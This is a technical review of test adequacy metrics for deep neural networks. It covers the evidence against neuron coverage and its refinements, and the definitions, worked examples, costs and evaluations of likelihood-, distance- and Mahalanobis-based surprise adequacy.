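# Distribution-based and mutation-based test adequacy for deep learning

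## Test adequacy and the case against neuron coverage

A test adequacy metric is meant to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a piece of software. For ordinary programs, the usual metric is code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run. Neural networks need a different metric because their behaviour depends far more on numerical weights than on lines of code. In 2017, researchers proposed neuron coverage, which counts the artificial neurons that a test set activates. It quickly became popular but then performed badly in experiments. Researchers have developed two families of alternatives. Distribution-based metrics compare test inputs with the network's training data, and mutation-based metrics measure whether the tests expose faults deliberately introduced into the network.

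### What a good score can hide

To build a network that reads handwritten digits, developers feed it thousands of labelled images, called the training data. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. The developers then run the network on test data, which are images not used in training, and report its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. A wrong output is called a misprediction.

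Accuracy depends on the test set as much as on the network. Suppose a pedestrian detector is tested on 980 daylight images and 20 night images, and gets every daylight image right and every night image wrong. Its accuracy is 98%. Removing the night images raises accuracy to 100%, though the detector is no safer. A developer who did not already suspect a problem at night would not discover it from either figure. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, observe that test data usually do not fully represent future data. They distinguish test error, which a developer can measure on the available images, from generalisation error, the expected error over all valid inputs, which is what matters to anyone deploying the system.

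Two kinds of unusual input are common in this literature. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network mispredicts it. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the network was trained for, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit reader. It is not obvious that a test set should include either kind. Mislabeling a shoe is arguably not a fault in a digit reader, but a metric that rewards inputs just for being unusual would still give a test set credit for including the shoe.

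Accuracy measures how well a model performs on a test suite, and an adequacy metric is supposed to measure how good the suite itself is. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes such a metric as quantifying how adequately a test suite tests the software with respect to a set of test conditions. These conditions can be strict in conventional engineering. Avionics guidance, for example, calls for MC/DC coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition feeding into a decision can change the outcome on its own. Developers can use such a target to find which parts of the program need more tests and to justify stopping once they reach it.

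Code coverage doesn't help show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, since the same few lines of matrix arithmetic run for practically every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues made this point in *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that introduced neuron coverage. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network and compared the share of Python lines executed with the share of neurons activated. They judged neuron coverage a much better measure of how comprehensive the testing had been.

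### Counting neurons

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the rest alone. The result is the neuron's activation. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

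$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ out(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons and $out(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$.

A toy network from Sun and colleagues shows how easily this number reaches its ceiling. It takes two input values and has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each, with all the constants set to zero. Call the neurons a1 to a3 and b1 to b3. With their weights, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) produce these activations:

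| Input | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Neuron b1, for instance, has weights 2, −7 and 1, so the first input gives it 2·1 − 7·0 + 1·1 = 3. The second gives it −14, which ReLU turns into zero. At a threshold of 0, the first input covers four of the six neurons, or 67%. Adding the second input raises coverage to 100%. Six neurons allow up to 64 combinations of on and off, and the two tests produce two of them.

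Real networks are harder to cover, but how much harder depends on the threshold. All 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three networks that Pei and colleagues tested. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of 100-image suites on eight networks, with activations rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each layer. The same images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75, and no theory establishes which threshold is correct.

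Ma and colleagues proposed finer counts in a 2018 paper, *DeepGauge*. They first record the lowest and highest activation that each neuron reaches on the training data. *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts that range into $k$ equal sections and asks how many of them the tests land in:

$$KMNC = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{sections of } n \text{ that the tests reach})}{k \times |N|}$$

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) looks outside the range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test drives above their training maximum and $L$ the set that some test drives below their minimum, then

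$$NBC = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}, \qquad SNAC = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

where SNAC, strong neuron activation coverage, keeps only the upper side.

If every neuron in the toy network ranged from 0 to 10 in training, then with $k = 5$ each section is 2 wide, and there are 30 sections in all. The two tests reach one section each for a1, a3, b2 and b3 and two each for a2 and b1, which makes 8 of 30, or 27%. The activation of 12 at b2 lies above the training maximum, so SNAC is 1/6 (17%) and NBC is 1/12 (8%). Coverage is low on all three measures, although the same test set looked complete under the basic count. The objections to neuron coverage began with a separate question, whether the missing 73% of sections has anything to do with the network's mistakes.

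### Experiments on coverage and faults

Early support for these metrics came largely from adversarial examples. *DeepGauge* reported that adding them to a test set raised coverage, and took this as a sign that higher coverage meant a better chance of finding defects. Li, Ma and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short, preliminary study. They found that adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find failures wherever it looks, so its success is weak evidence that higher coverage helps find defects. Sekhon and Fleming, in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), also observed that faulty corner cases kept turning up after neuron coverage had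 reached 100%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest direct test of neuron coverage. They needed many test suites that differed in coverage, so they began with 100 images spread evenly over the classes and perturbed them with one of two standard adversarial attacks, Carlini-Wagner (CW) or projected gradient descent (PGD). Both attacks search for a small change to the image that makes the network err. They modified the attack's objective to penalize uneven activation within a layer, and could activate more neurons by increasing the penalty's weight. Six of their networks classified digits or small photographs, and two predicted steering angles from road images. They generated 2,095 suites containing over 200,000 images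 in total.

For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they then correlated neuron coverage with the share of perturbed images that the network got wrong. Of the 64 combinations, two gave a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more) and 33 gave a negative one. Both strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from one digit classifier under the CW attack. Under PGD, the same classifier at the same two thresholds gave −0.16 and −0.10. A correlation that changes sign with the attack is not much use for deciding whether a test set is good enough.

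Higher coverage also made the tests worse in other ways. It correlated strongly and positively with how natural the images looked in only 1 of 64 comparisons, and with how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the classes in only 3 of 64. In one demonstration, the team perturbed 30 correctly classified images of each digit until coverage had risen by about 40%, after which 45% of the outputs were "8". Eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage is to push every image towards an eight.

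Neuron coverage's poor results are partly due to the experiment's design. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on the penalty rose from 0 to 100,000, and some drop is expected when an optimiser has to flatten activations as well as fool the network. The experiment is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to judge an existing test set, and the team does not call the metric useless.

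At the same conference, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) examined the question through retraining in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They followed the analogy with ordinary software, where developers write tests that reach new code, fix the bugs these reveal, and end up with a better program. Using eight networks and three image datasets, they added 250 adversarial images to the training data in each of ten steps, choosing the images that raised coverage most, and retrained the network after every step. Coverage rose throughout, except at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, where the original data already scored 100% on the basic count. None of the eleven measures of robustness to attack rose or fell steadily with coverage. No correlation between a coverage criterion and a robustness measure was larger than 0.4 in either direction. The criteria included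 two surprise-based scores, early members of the distribution-based family, which did no better than the neuron counts.

Two smaller results from Yan and colleagues are perhaps more damaging to neuron coverage. They modified a gradient-based attack to limit the change in coverage, and it still fooled the networks almost 100% of the time. A tester can therefore find many failures while coverage barely changes. They also examined one of the most fine-grained coverage metrics, which counts the distinct patterns among the most active neurons in each layer. The count grew almost linearly with the number of inputs, at nearly the same rate for harmless images as for adversarial ones, so it measured little more than the size of the test set.

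Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work with a larger network and a fourth dataset, of satellite images, and added a new comparison. In each round, they generated images that the current network misclassified, then retrained one series of networks on the images that raised coverage and another on those that did not. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, the first series should do better. The difference was not statistically significant on any of the eleven quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The lowest p-values are compatible with a small effect that a larger experiment might detect, but a small effect would be weak grounds for relying on coverage.

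These retraining studies measure how well a network performs after it is trained on the tests, which is only indirect evidence of whether a test set exposes faults in the existing network. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) provides more direct evidence for the same conclusion. It compared several coverage criteria in a single tool and reports that many of them are insensitive to both the functional diversity of a test suite and its ability to detect defects.

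Refining the count would not answer another objection. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the possibility that a test set scores high coverage simply because it shares the biases of the training set. If the pedestrian detector's training images all showed daylight, its neurons respond to features of daylight scenes, and a daylight test set can activate every one of them. No neuron is left inactive to show the tester that night-time scenes are missing.

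### The defence, and what came next

Some defenders accept that the basic count is too weak and propose stricter ones. As early as 2018, Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. A test suite covers a pair only if it contains two inputs between which the first neuron switches on or off, the others in its layer stay as they were, and the second neuron switches too. This at least tests how neurons affect one another, which a plain count does not.

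Another reply is that critics hold neuron coverage to a standard that code coverage might not meet either. Of the two 2020 studies, Yan and colleagues treat the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that code coverage does not correlate strongly with how effective a test suite is. If that finding is right, the failure of neuron coverage is less surprising, but this is not a good reason to trust neuron coverage.

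The best defence of neuron coverage concerns what the experiments counted as a fault. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that coverage and the power to reveal faults are different properties even in ordinary software, since a handful of edge cases may expose many bugs while running little of the program. They add that work on coverage has relied almost entirely on adversarial examples, while developers also worry about coding errors, badly chosen training settings and ordinary images that the network gets wrong. So the studies of 2020 and 2022, like the early results in the metric's favour, are mostly evidence about one narrow kind of failure.

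Kim and colleagues do not go on to rescue neuron-based metrics. Most of their paper takes apart Neural Coverage, a 2023 replacement by Yuan and colleagues that drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Add two more, at +5 and −5, and the variance drops to 62.5, so that extra testing has lowered the score. Yuan and colleagues get round this by counting only inputs that raise the score, but then the order of the tests matters, and shuffling one set of test images moved the result by as much as 10.42%. (Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped to invent a competing metric.)

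Research on coverage-guided testing has continued despite these criticisms. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers and describe the approach as a central paradigm in the field. They acknowledge that it assumes errors are more likely to surface when tests explore more of a model's behaviour. They also list the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge, so the link needed to justify the metric had still not been established eight years after *DeepXplore*.

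Yan and colleagues suggest that what a network has learned may lie in the distribution of its whole activation vector, and that whether any single neuron is on may mean little. Kim, Feldt and Yoo had already built a metric that uses the whole vector. Their metric, surprise adequacy, scores a test input by how far its activations lie from those produced by the training data. They presented it in May 2019, in the same conference session in which Li and colleagues called structural coverage misleading. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) distinguishes structural coverage, which tracks the parts of a network that the tests reach, from non-structural coverage, which does not.

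In the mutation-based approach, a tester makes copies of the network, introduces a known fault into each, and counts how many of these mutants the test set distinguishes from the original. Kim and colleagues also recommend using planted faults to evaluate coverage criteria, because there is no comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

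## Scoring how unfamiliar one input is

Neuron coverage describes a whole test set and is almost useless for comparing two inputs. With 1,000 sections per neuron, for example, a single image scores 1/1,000 on *k*-multisection coverage, or slightly less if it pushes some neurons outside their training range, no matter how far outside. Surprise adequacy (SA) scores each input separately. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, expect a network to make more mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. They also think an input can be too surprising, since a picture of a traffic sign is a poor test of a network that classifies animals.

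### Recording the traces

Every version of SA starts from activation traces. An activation trace, written $\alpha_N(x)$, is the list of activations that a chosen group of neurons $N$ produces for one input $x$. With 128 neurons in the group, each trace is a point in a 128-dimensional space. The tester runs all the training inputs through the trained network, stores their traces, and compares each new input's trace with the stored ones.

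Before that, the tester has to choose which neurons to use. Large networks have tens of thousands, so most studies use a single layer, often the last one before the output, and the choice of layer can change the results considerably. The tester can then drop neurons that barely vary. A neuron that gives nearly the same output for every training image adds little to an estimate of what is normal, so Kim and colleagues removed neurons whose variance over the training data was below $10^{-5}$ before computing their likelihood-based score. This risks removing useful neurons, because one that is inactive on all the training data but activates on a new input is a good sign that the input is unfamiliar.

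In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023), a longer journal version of the work, Kim, Feldt and Yoo tried several thresholds. In a 128-neuron layer of a digit classifier, a threshold of $10^{-5}$ kept 120 neurons, $10^{-3}$ kept 70, and $10^{-2}$ kept only four. Across this network and another that classified small photographs, the $10^{-3}$ threshold improved the detection of adversarial examples in 18 of 30 comparisons with the full layer, which is only weak support for pruning except where the calculation fails without it.

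For a classifier, the last step is to narrow the comparison to one class. If the network assigns the new input to class $c$, the tester compares its trace only with those of training inputs that the network also assigns to $c$:

$$T_c = \{t \in T : D(t) = c\}$$

Here $T$ is the training set and $D(t)$ is the class that the network predicts for $t$. A badly written 1 that the network classifies as a 7 might not stand out among all the training digits, but it may be unusual among the 7s. The comparison uses the network's own prediction, so nobody has to label the new input first. This helps because labelling is often the most expensive part of testing.

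### Likelihood-based surprise

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation (KDE), which works like a smoothed histogram. KDE places a small hill over each training trace and averages the heights of all the hills at the new point:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x_i \in T_c} K_H\big(\alpha_N(x) - \alpha_N(x_i)\big), \qquad LSA(x) = -\log \hat f(x)$$

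The kernel $K_H$ is a Gaussian, and the bandwidth $H$ sets its width. The negative logarithm turns a low density into a high score.

Suppose the trace consists of one neuron, whose activations on two training inputs were 0 and 1, and the kernel is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new input with activation 0.5 lies 0.5 from both training points. The curve centered on each training point has a height of 0.352 there, so the density, which is the average of the two heights, is 0.352 and LSA is −ln 0.352 ≈ 1.04. For an activation of 3, the distances are 3 and 2, the heights are 0.0044 and 0.0540, and their average is 0.0292, so LSA is about 3.53. For an activation of 6, LSA is about 14.11.

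These values depend heavily on the bandwidth, which is the width of the bell curve. Halving it lowers the first score to 0.73 and raises the second to 8.92. Kim and colleagues used Scott's rule, a standard formula that sets the width from the number of training points, their spread and the number of dimensions.

LSA has no natural scale either. It can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. Kim and colleagues needed a fixed range of LSA values for each network, and chose −180 to 2,000 for a digit classifier and −70 to 0 for a network that predicts steering angles. A score of 50 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which network and layer produced it. In a classifier, each class also has its own density estimate, so comparing scores between classes takes some care.

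LSA can also fail because it has to invert the covariance matrix of the traces, a table of how each pair of neurons varies together. The matrix has no inverse if some neurons' outputs are exact combinations of others, or if the traces don't outnumber the neurons. Rounding errors can cause problems even when an inverse exists. In their 2018 experiments, Kim and colleagues found LSA infeasible over all of a network's neurons because of lost precision.

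Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, dealt with such crashes by adding a tiny amount to the matrix's diagonal and letting the tester keep only the neurons that varied most. In the rare cases that still failed, their program returned a surprise of 0. This keeps a long experiment running, but a failed calculation can then be mistaken for a familiar input. Kim and Yoo (2025), in *DANDI*, instead compressed the traces to 512 dimensions for one network and 1,024 for another. They used principal component analysis, which re-expresses the traces along the directions in which they vary most.

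### Distance-based surprise

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) replaces the density estimate with two nearest-neighbour searches. The first finds $x_a$, the training input of the predicted class whose trace is closest to the new one. The second starts from $x_a$ and finds $x_b$, the closest training input that the network assigns to any other class. DSA is the ratio of the two distances:

$$dist_a = \|\alpha_N(x) - \alpha_N(x_a)\|, \qquad dist_b = \|\alpha_N(x_a) - \alpha_N(x_b)\|, \qquad DSA(x) = \frac{dist_a}{dist_b}$$

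If a new input has the trace (3, 0) and its nearest same-class training trace is (1, 0), then $dist_a$ is 2. The nearest trace of another class to (1, 0) is (5, 0), so $dist_b$ is 4, and DSA is 2/4 = 0.5.

The second distance, $dist_b$, is easy to get wrong because it starts from the training trace $x_a$, not the new input. Measured from the new input at (3, 0), it would be 2, and the score would double to 1. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) prints the correct equation but describes the distance as starting from the test input. Under the correct definition, $dist_b$ depends only on the training data. It measures how far $x_a$ is from the nearest trace of another class, and DSA divides the new input's distance from $x_a$ by it.

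Kim and colleagues designed DSA to give high scores to inputs near the boundary between two classes, which they consider the most valuable for testing. But an input can also get a high DSA just because it is far from every class. In the same example, suppose a second new input has the trace (−3, 0) and its nearest same-class trace is still (1, 0). It lies on the far side of its own class, well away from the other one, but its score is 4/4 = 1, twice that of the input halfway to the boundary.

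DSA needs classes because its second distance is measured to a trace from another class, and a network that predicts a steering angle has no classes. Kim and colleagues explain that the first distance alone would not be enough, because a trace can be some way from its nearest neighbour and still lie in a crowded part of the space. They therefore applied only LSA to their two steering networks in 2018.

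Because DSA relies on single neighbours, one unusual or mislabelled training image can also make an unfamiliar region look familiar. Adding one stray same-class trace at (3.1, 0) to the example lowers the score of (3, 0) from 0.5 to 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. LSA is less vulnerable to this when a class has many training inputs, since one stray trace then contributes only a small part of the average.

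### Mahalanobis surprise

The third version came out of work with Hyundai on a network that labels every pixel of a road image as lane, vehicle, road surface and so on. Each pixel has its own trace. The first training set had 16,549 images, which at 512 by 336 pixels comes to about 2.8 billion pixels, and LSA would have to compare each new pixel with all the stored ones of its class. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, wanted a summary of the traces that they could compute once and reuse. They chose the Mahalanobis distance, an old statistical measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction:

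$$MDSA(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha_N(x) - \mu_c)^\top S_c^{-1} (\alpha_N(x) - \mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of the training traces of class $c$, and $S_c$ is their covariance matrix.

The formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), its first neuron has a variance of 4, its second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The trace (2, 0) scores $\sqrt{4/4} = 1$, and (0, 2) scores $\sqrt{4/1} = 2$. The second trace is more surprising because the second neuron deviates that far from its mean less often. The 2023 journal article prints the formula with the covariance matrix itself in place of its inverse, which would give scores of 4 and 2 and reverse the order. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the article's analysis of the computation required includes a matrix inversion, so the 2020 formula is the one to use when implementing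 MDSA.

Despite its name, MDSA is closer to LSA than to DSA. If the traces of a class formed a single Gaussian cloud, MDSA would rank inputs by how unlikely they were. MDSA can be badly wrong when the traces form several clouds. Suppose half of a class's training activations are near 0 and half are near 10. The mean is 5, so an input at 5 gets an MDSA score of zero, although no training input was near it. LSA with a unit kernel would give that input a score of about 13.4. Researchers have therefore proposed multimodal variants, which Weiss and Tonella describe and test. One sorts the traces into clusters and fits a separate MDSA to each, and another replaces LSA's kernel estimate with a mixture of Gaussians.

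Kim and colleagues checked in 2023 whether the three scores rank inputs in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. LSA and MDSA agreed fairly well on six networks, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.94. DSA agreed with both on three of the four classifiers, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.86. On the fourth, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, DSA ranked inputs quite differently from the other two scores, with a correlation of 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA.

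The journal article recommends MDSA for general use because it requires the least computation. Other researchers have not adopted it as the standard. *MetaSel* (2025), which presents a method for choosing tests, includes all three scores among its baselines. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 metrics, including LSA and DSA but not MDSA.

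### Time, memory and sampling

MNIST has 60,000 training digits in ten classes of roughly equal size. To compute DSA for one new digit, a program measures about 6,000 distances to traces of the same class, then about 54,000 from the nearest of those traces to the traces of other classes. Scoring the 10,000 test digits takes about 600 million distance calculations, each over every neuron in the trace. The total grows with the training set size times the test set size. LSA also compares each new trace with every stored trace of its class. MDSA uses only the mean and the inverted matrix, so once these are computed, the time to score a new input does not depend on the size of the training set.

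Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found that the original program was responsible for much of the computation time. They rewrote it to process many inputs at once, spread the work over several processor cores, and collect predictions and activations in one pass through the network instead of two. The time to compute DSA for the MNIST test set fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds on a desktop computer, and from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop. The time for LSA fell from 10 seconds to 4 on the laptop but stayed at 12 on the desktop. They timed each computation once and excluded preparation, such as recording the training traces.

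The faster method needs more memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that with traces of 1,600 neurons, eight parallel threads and 32 inputs per batch, it could need more than 98 gigabytes in the worst case. They also measured much longer times in 2022. Ranking a set of MNIST test images using traces of that length took 1,060 seconds with DSA, 152 with LSA and 60 with MDSA. A simple uncertainty score computed from the network's output probabilities took about one second. Reported times for DSA on MNIST thus range from four seconds to more than 17 minutes, so a prospective user can learn little from a single timing.

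A tester can also reduce computing time by keeping only some of the training traces. In the 2023 article, Kim and colleagues drew random samples and checked whether the surprise scores still ranked the test inputs in the same order. The table shows the time in seconds with all the training data and with a 10% sample, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Training data | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
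|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 84 → 12 (0.94) | 494 → 44 (0.88) | 7.8 → 5.6 (0.98) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 325 → 50 (0.98) | 1,805 → 135 (0.92) | 16 → 9.9 (0.99) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 89 → 17 (0.95) | 432 → 42 (0.80) | 26 → 10 (0.98) |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 27 → 14 (undefined) | 333 → 39 (0.83) | 20 → 11 (0.64) |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 16,276 → failed | not reported | 15,304 → 1,617 (0.75) |

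A 10% sample made the calculation 5.28 times faster on average, where the average excludes ImageNet and includes two additional steering networks. DSA sped up the most because it spends almost all its running time calculating distances.

The article describes all the correlations outside ImageNet as above 0.80, but some of the CIFAR-100 correlations are not. The likely cause is that the 10% sample has too few traces per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a 10% sample leaves about 50 traces, while the layer has 64 neurons. Fifty points can't determine how 64 neurons vary together, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. With a 30% sample, or about 150 traces per class, the correlations for LSA and MDSA rose to 0.95 and 0.96. These two scores need enough traces in each class relative to the number of neurons, and a percentage of the whole training set doesn't show whether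 there are enough.

The ImageNet figures also qualify the case for MDSA, because with over a million training images, LSA took about four and a half hours and MDSA about four and a quarter. Most of that time was spent running the training images through the network to record their traces, which every version of SA requires. MDSA's advantage is greatest when a tester prepares the traces once and then scores many new inputs. According to the journal article, inverting the matrix will usually dominate the preparation time in complex networks, but this would require $d^{0.373}$ to exceed $N$, where $d$ is the number of neurons in the trace and $N$ is the number of training inputs. For the 128-neuron layer of the article's digit classifier, $d^{0.373}$ is about 6 and $N$ is 50,000.

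Weiss and colleagues tested sampling by a different standard, asking whether a smaller training set made SA worse at telling altered images from ordinary ones. They tried three ways of choosing the traces to keep:

- Uniform sampling picks them at random.
- Unsurprising-first sampling keeps the most typical examples of each class, in order to exclude noise.
- Neighbour-free sampling removes one of any two traces of the same class that are nearly identical.

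With a third of the MNIST training data, DSA's ability to detect adversarial images fell by less than 1% under uniform random and neighbour-free sampling, and by less than 2% under unsurprising-first sampling. For images with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast, random sampling did slightly better than the other two methods. LSA needed about half the training data. The team tested it only with random samples, because thinning out the most crowded regions would distort the density that LSA is meant to estimate.

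Even small speedups matter when a program computes surprise repeatedly. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), for example, describes an automated search for test images that uses DSA to score candidates. Vekariya and colleagues avoid the neighbour search by measuring each test input's distance from the centre of its class. Their method ran 36 times faster on average than coverage based on DSA, but it uses the input's true class, so someone has to label the test data first.

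### Retrained networks and missing training data

Training a network involves chance, including random initial weights, so two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can produce different activation traces for the same image. Weiss and colleagues measured the effect on SA by training 100 such networks on MNIST. For each network, they calculated the AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image has a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 for random guessing).

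For adversarial images, LSA averaged 0.924 but ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, depending on the network. DSA's spread was much smaller, at 0.023. Some of this variation may come from the attack, which tailors its images to each network. The corrupted images did not depend on the network. On these images, LSA ranged from 0.758 to 0.795 and DSA from 0.828 to 0.842. DSA's worst result was better than LSA's best, so its higher ranking was not due to chance differences in training.

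Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and taking the mean. This is sensible for researchers comparing methods, but less useful to a developer releasing one particular network, because the mean doesn't show how reliable the scores are for that network. The evidence also comes from a single, unusually clean dataset, and the team asked for further experiments to establish whether LSA is generally less stable than DSA. To account for variation between networks, Weiss and Tonella repeated their 2022 experiments on 100 trained networks.

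A more basic obstacle is that SA requires the training data. A developer who downloads a ready-made network may never see its training images, and private or copyrighted data may be unavailable. Kim and Yoo created substitutes by asking the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a real image of" each class. They ran these images through the network and computed LSA against the resulting traces. The new scores ranked test images much as the originals did, with rank correlations of 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.852 on 15 ImageNet classes. The raw scores often covered a different range, so a tester could not reuse a cut-off chosen with the real training data.

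The substitutes also depend on the generated images fitting the dataset's definition of each class. Among the CIFAR-10 classes, "truck" gave one of the poorest matches between the two sets of scores. CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks from that class, and Kim and Yoo suspect that the generator produced some.

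## Whether surprising inputs are the ones a network gets wrong

Testers can use surprise scores to rank unlabelled inputs. For example, a team with 10,000 new images and enough money to label 500 wants those 500 to contain as many mispredictions as possible. Picking the most surprising images usually finds more mispredictions than picking at random. Ranking the images by the network's own output probabilities usually finds even more, and takes almost no extra computation.

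### Accuracy along the ranking

In 2018, Kim and colleagues sorted the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by surprise. They measured accuracy on the least surprising images, then on larger sets that added increasingly surprising ones. Accuracy fell as the sets grew. In their 2023 article, they found the same trend on other datasets, including ImageNet, so it is not limited to small images.

This shows that surprise and error are related, but not how closely. Any score even slightly related to error would produce a falling curve, so it is more useful to compare surprise with other rankings.

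Surprise is only loosely linked to error. Among altered road images for a steering network, Kim and colleagues found high LSA and MDSA scores for some that were hardly distorted but had a brownish tinge, which was rare in the training data. A network can also get unsurprising inputs wrong. If many crossed 7s in the training data were labelled as 1s, a new crossed 7 would produce a familiar trace and a wrong answer.

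### Detecting adversarial examples

Much of the early evidence for surprise came from a different task, telling adversarial examples from ordinary test images. The usual measure is again the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Suppose two adversarial images have surprise scores of 5 and 3, and two ordinary images score 4 and 1. A cut-off of 4.5 flags one adversarial image and no ordinary ones, while a cut-off of 2 flags both adversarial images and one ordinary image. The ROC curve plots the share of adversarial images flagged against the share of ordinary images flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the share of adversarial-ordinary pairs in which the adversarial image scores higher, which here is three out of four, or 75%.

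Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 adversarial images with each of five attacks. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise adversarial images from their surprise scores, using 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 ordinary images, and tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. With DSA computed over all of the network's neurons, the AUC ranged from 96.97% to 99.38% on MNIST and from 71.66% to 92.84% on CIFAR-10.

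Computing surprise from a single layer gave less predictable results. This table shows the AUC for LSA at three depths of the CIFAR-10 network, in percent:

| Layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 93.3 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 73.5 |
| Fourth activation layer | 83.3 | 62.7 | 86.2 | 80.4 |
| Deepest layer | 59.3 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 62.2 |

FGSM changes the image in one step, and the two BIM attacks take many small steps. In their usual form, BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while BIM-B continues well past that point. At the deepest layer, LSA separates BIM-B images from ordinary ones almost perfectly but performs close to chance on BIM-A. It apparently detects images that an attack has pushed far into another class, but not those that have only just crossed the boundary. The best layer for one attack can be the worst for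 another, so a tester would have to know the attack before choosing the layer.

In the 2023 article, Kim and colleagues tested more networks and found that the deepest hidden layer gave the best detection of adversarial inputs in only 17 of 57 cases. Earlier researchers had assumed that this layer was the most informative.

On the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, LSA had an AUC of only 37.96% for Carlini-Wagner examples. Its AUC for the same attack was above 99% at each of the three earlier layers that Kim and colleagues tried, and DSA scored 99.10% at the last one. An AUC below 50% means that the adversarial images tended to be less surprising than ordinary test images. This can happen because LSA compares an input only with training examples of the class the network predicts. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8 and moves its trace into a crowded region of the 8s,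 LSA will be low.

In the journal article, the AUC was 68.88% with all 128 neurons in that layer. Dropping the eight that varied least cut it to 33.64%, and dropping nine more brought it back to 64.45%. Eight nearly constant neurons are unlikely to matter that much, and 100 − 33.64 is 66.36, which is close to the other two figures. Logistic regression has to learn from its training images whether high or low surprise indicates an attack, and in this experiment it was trained on only 1% of the images, so it probably learned opposite rules in different runs. If so, the two higher AUCs came from treating low surprise as the sign of an attack. Carlini-Wagner images were then less surprising than ordinary ones in all three cases, and a tester who labels the most surprising images first would miss them.

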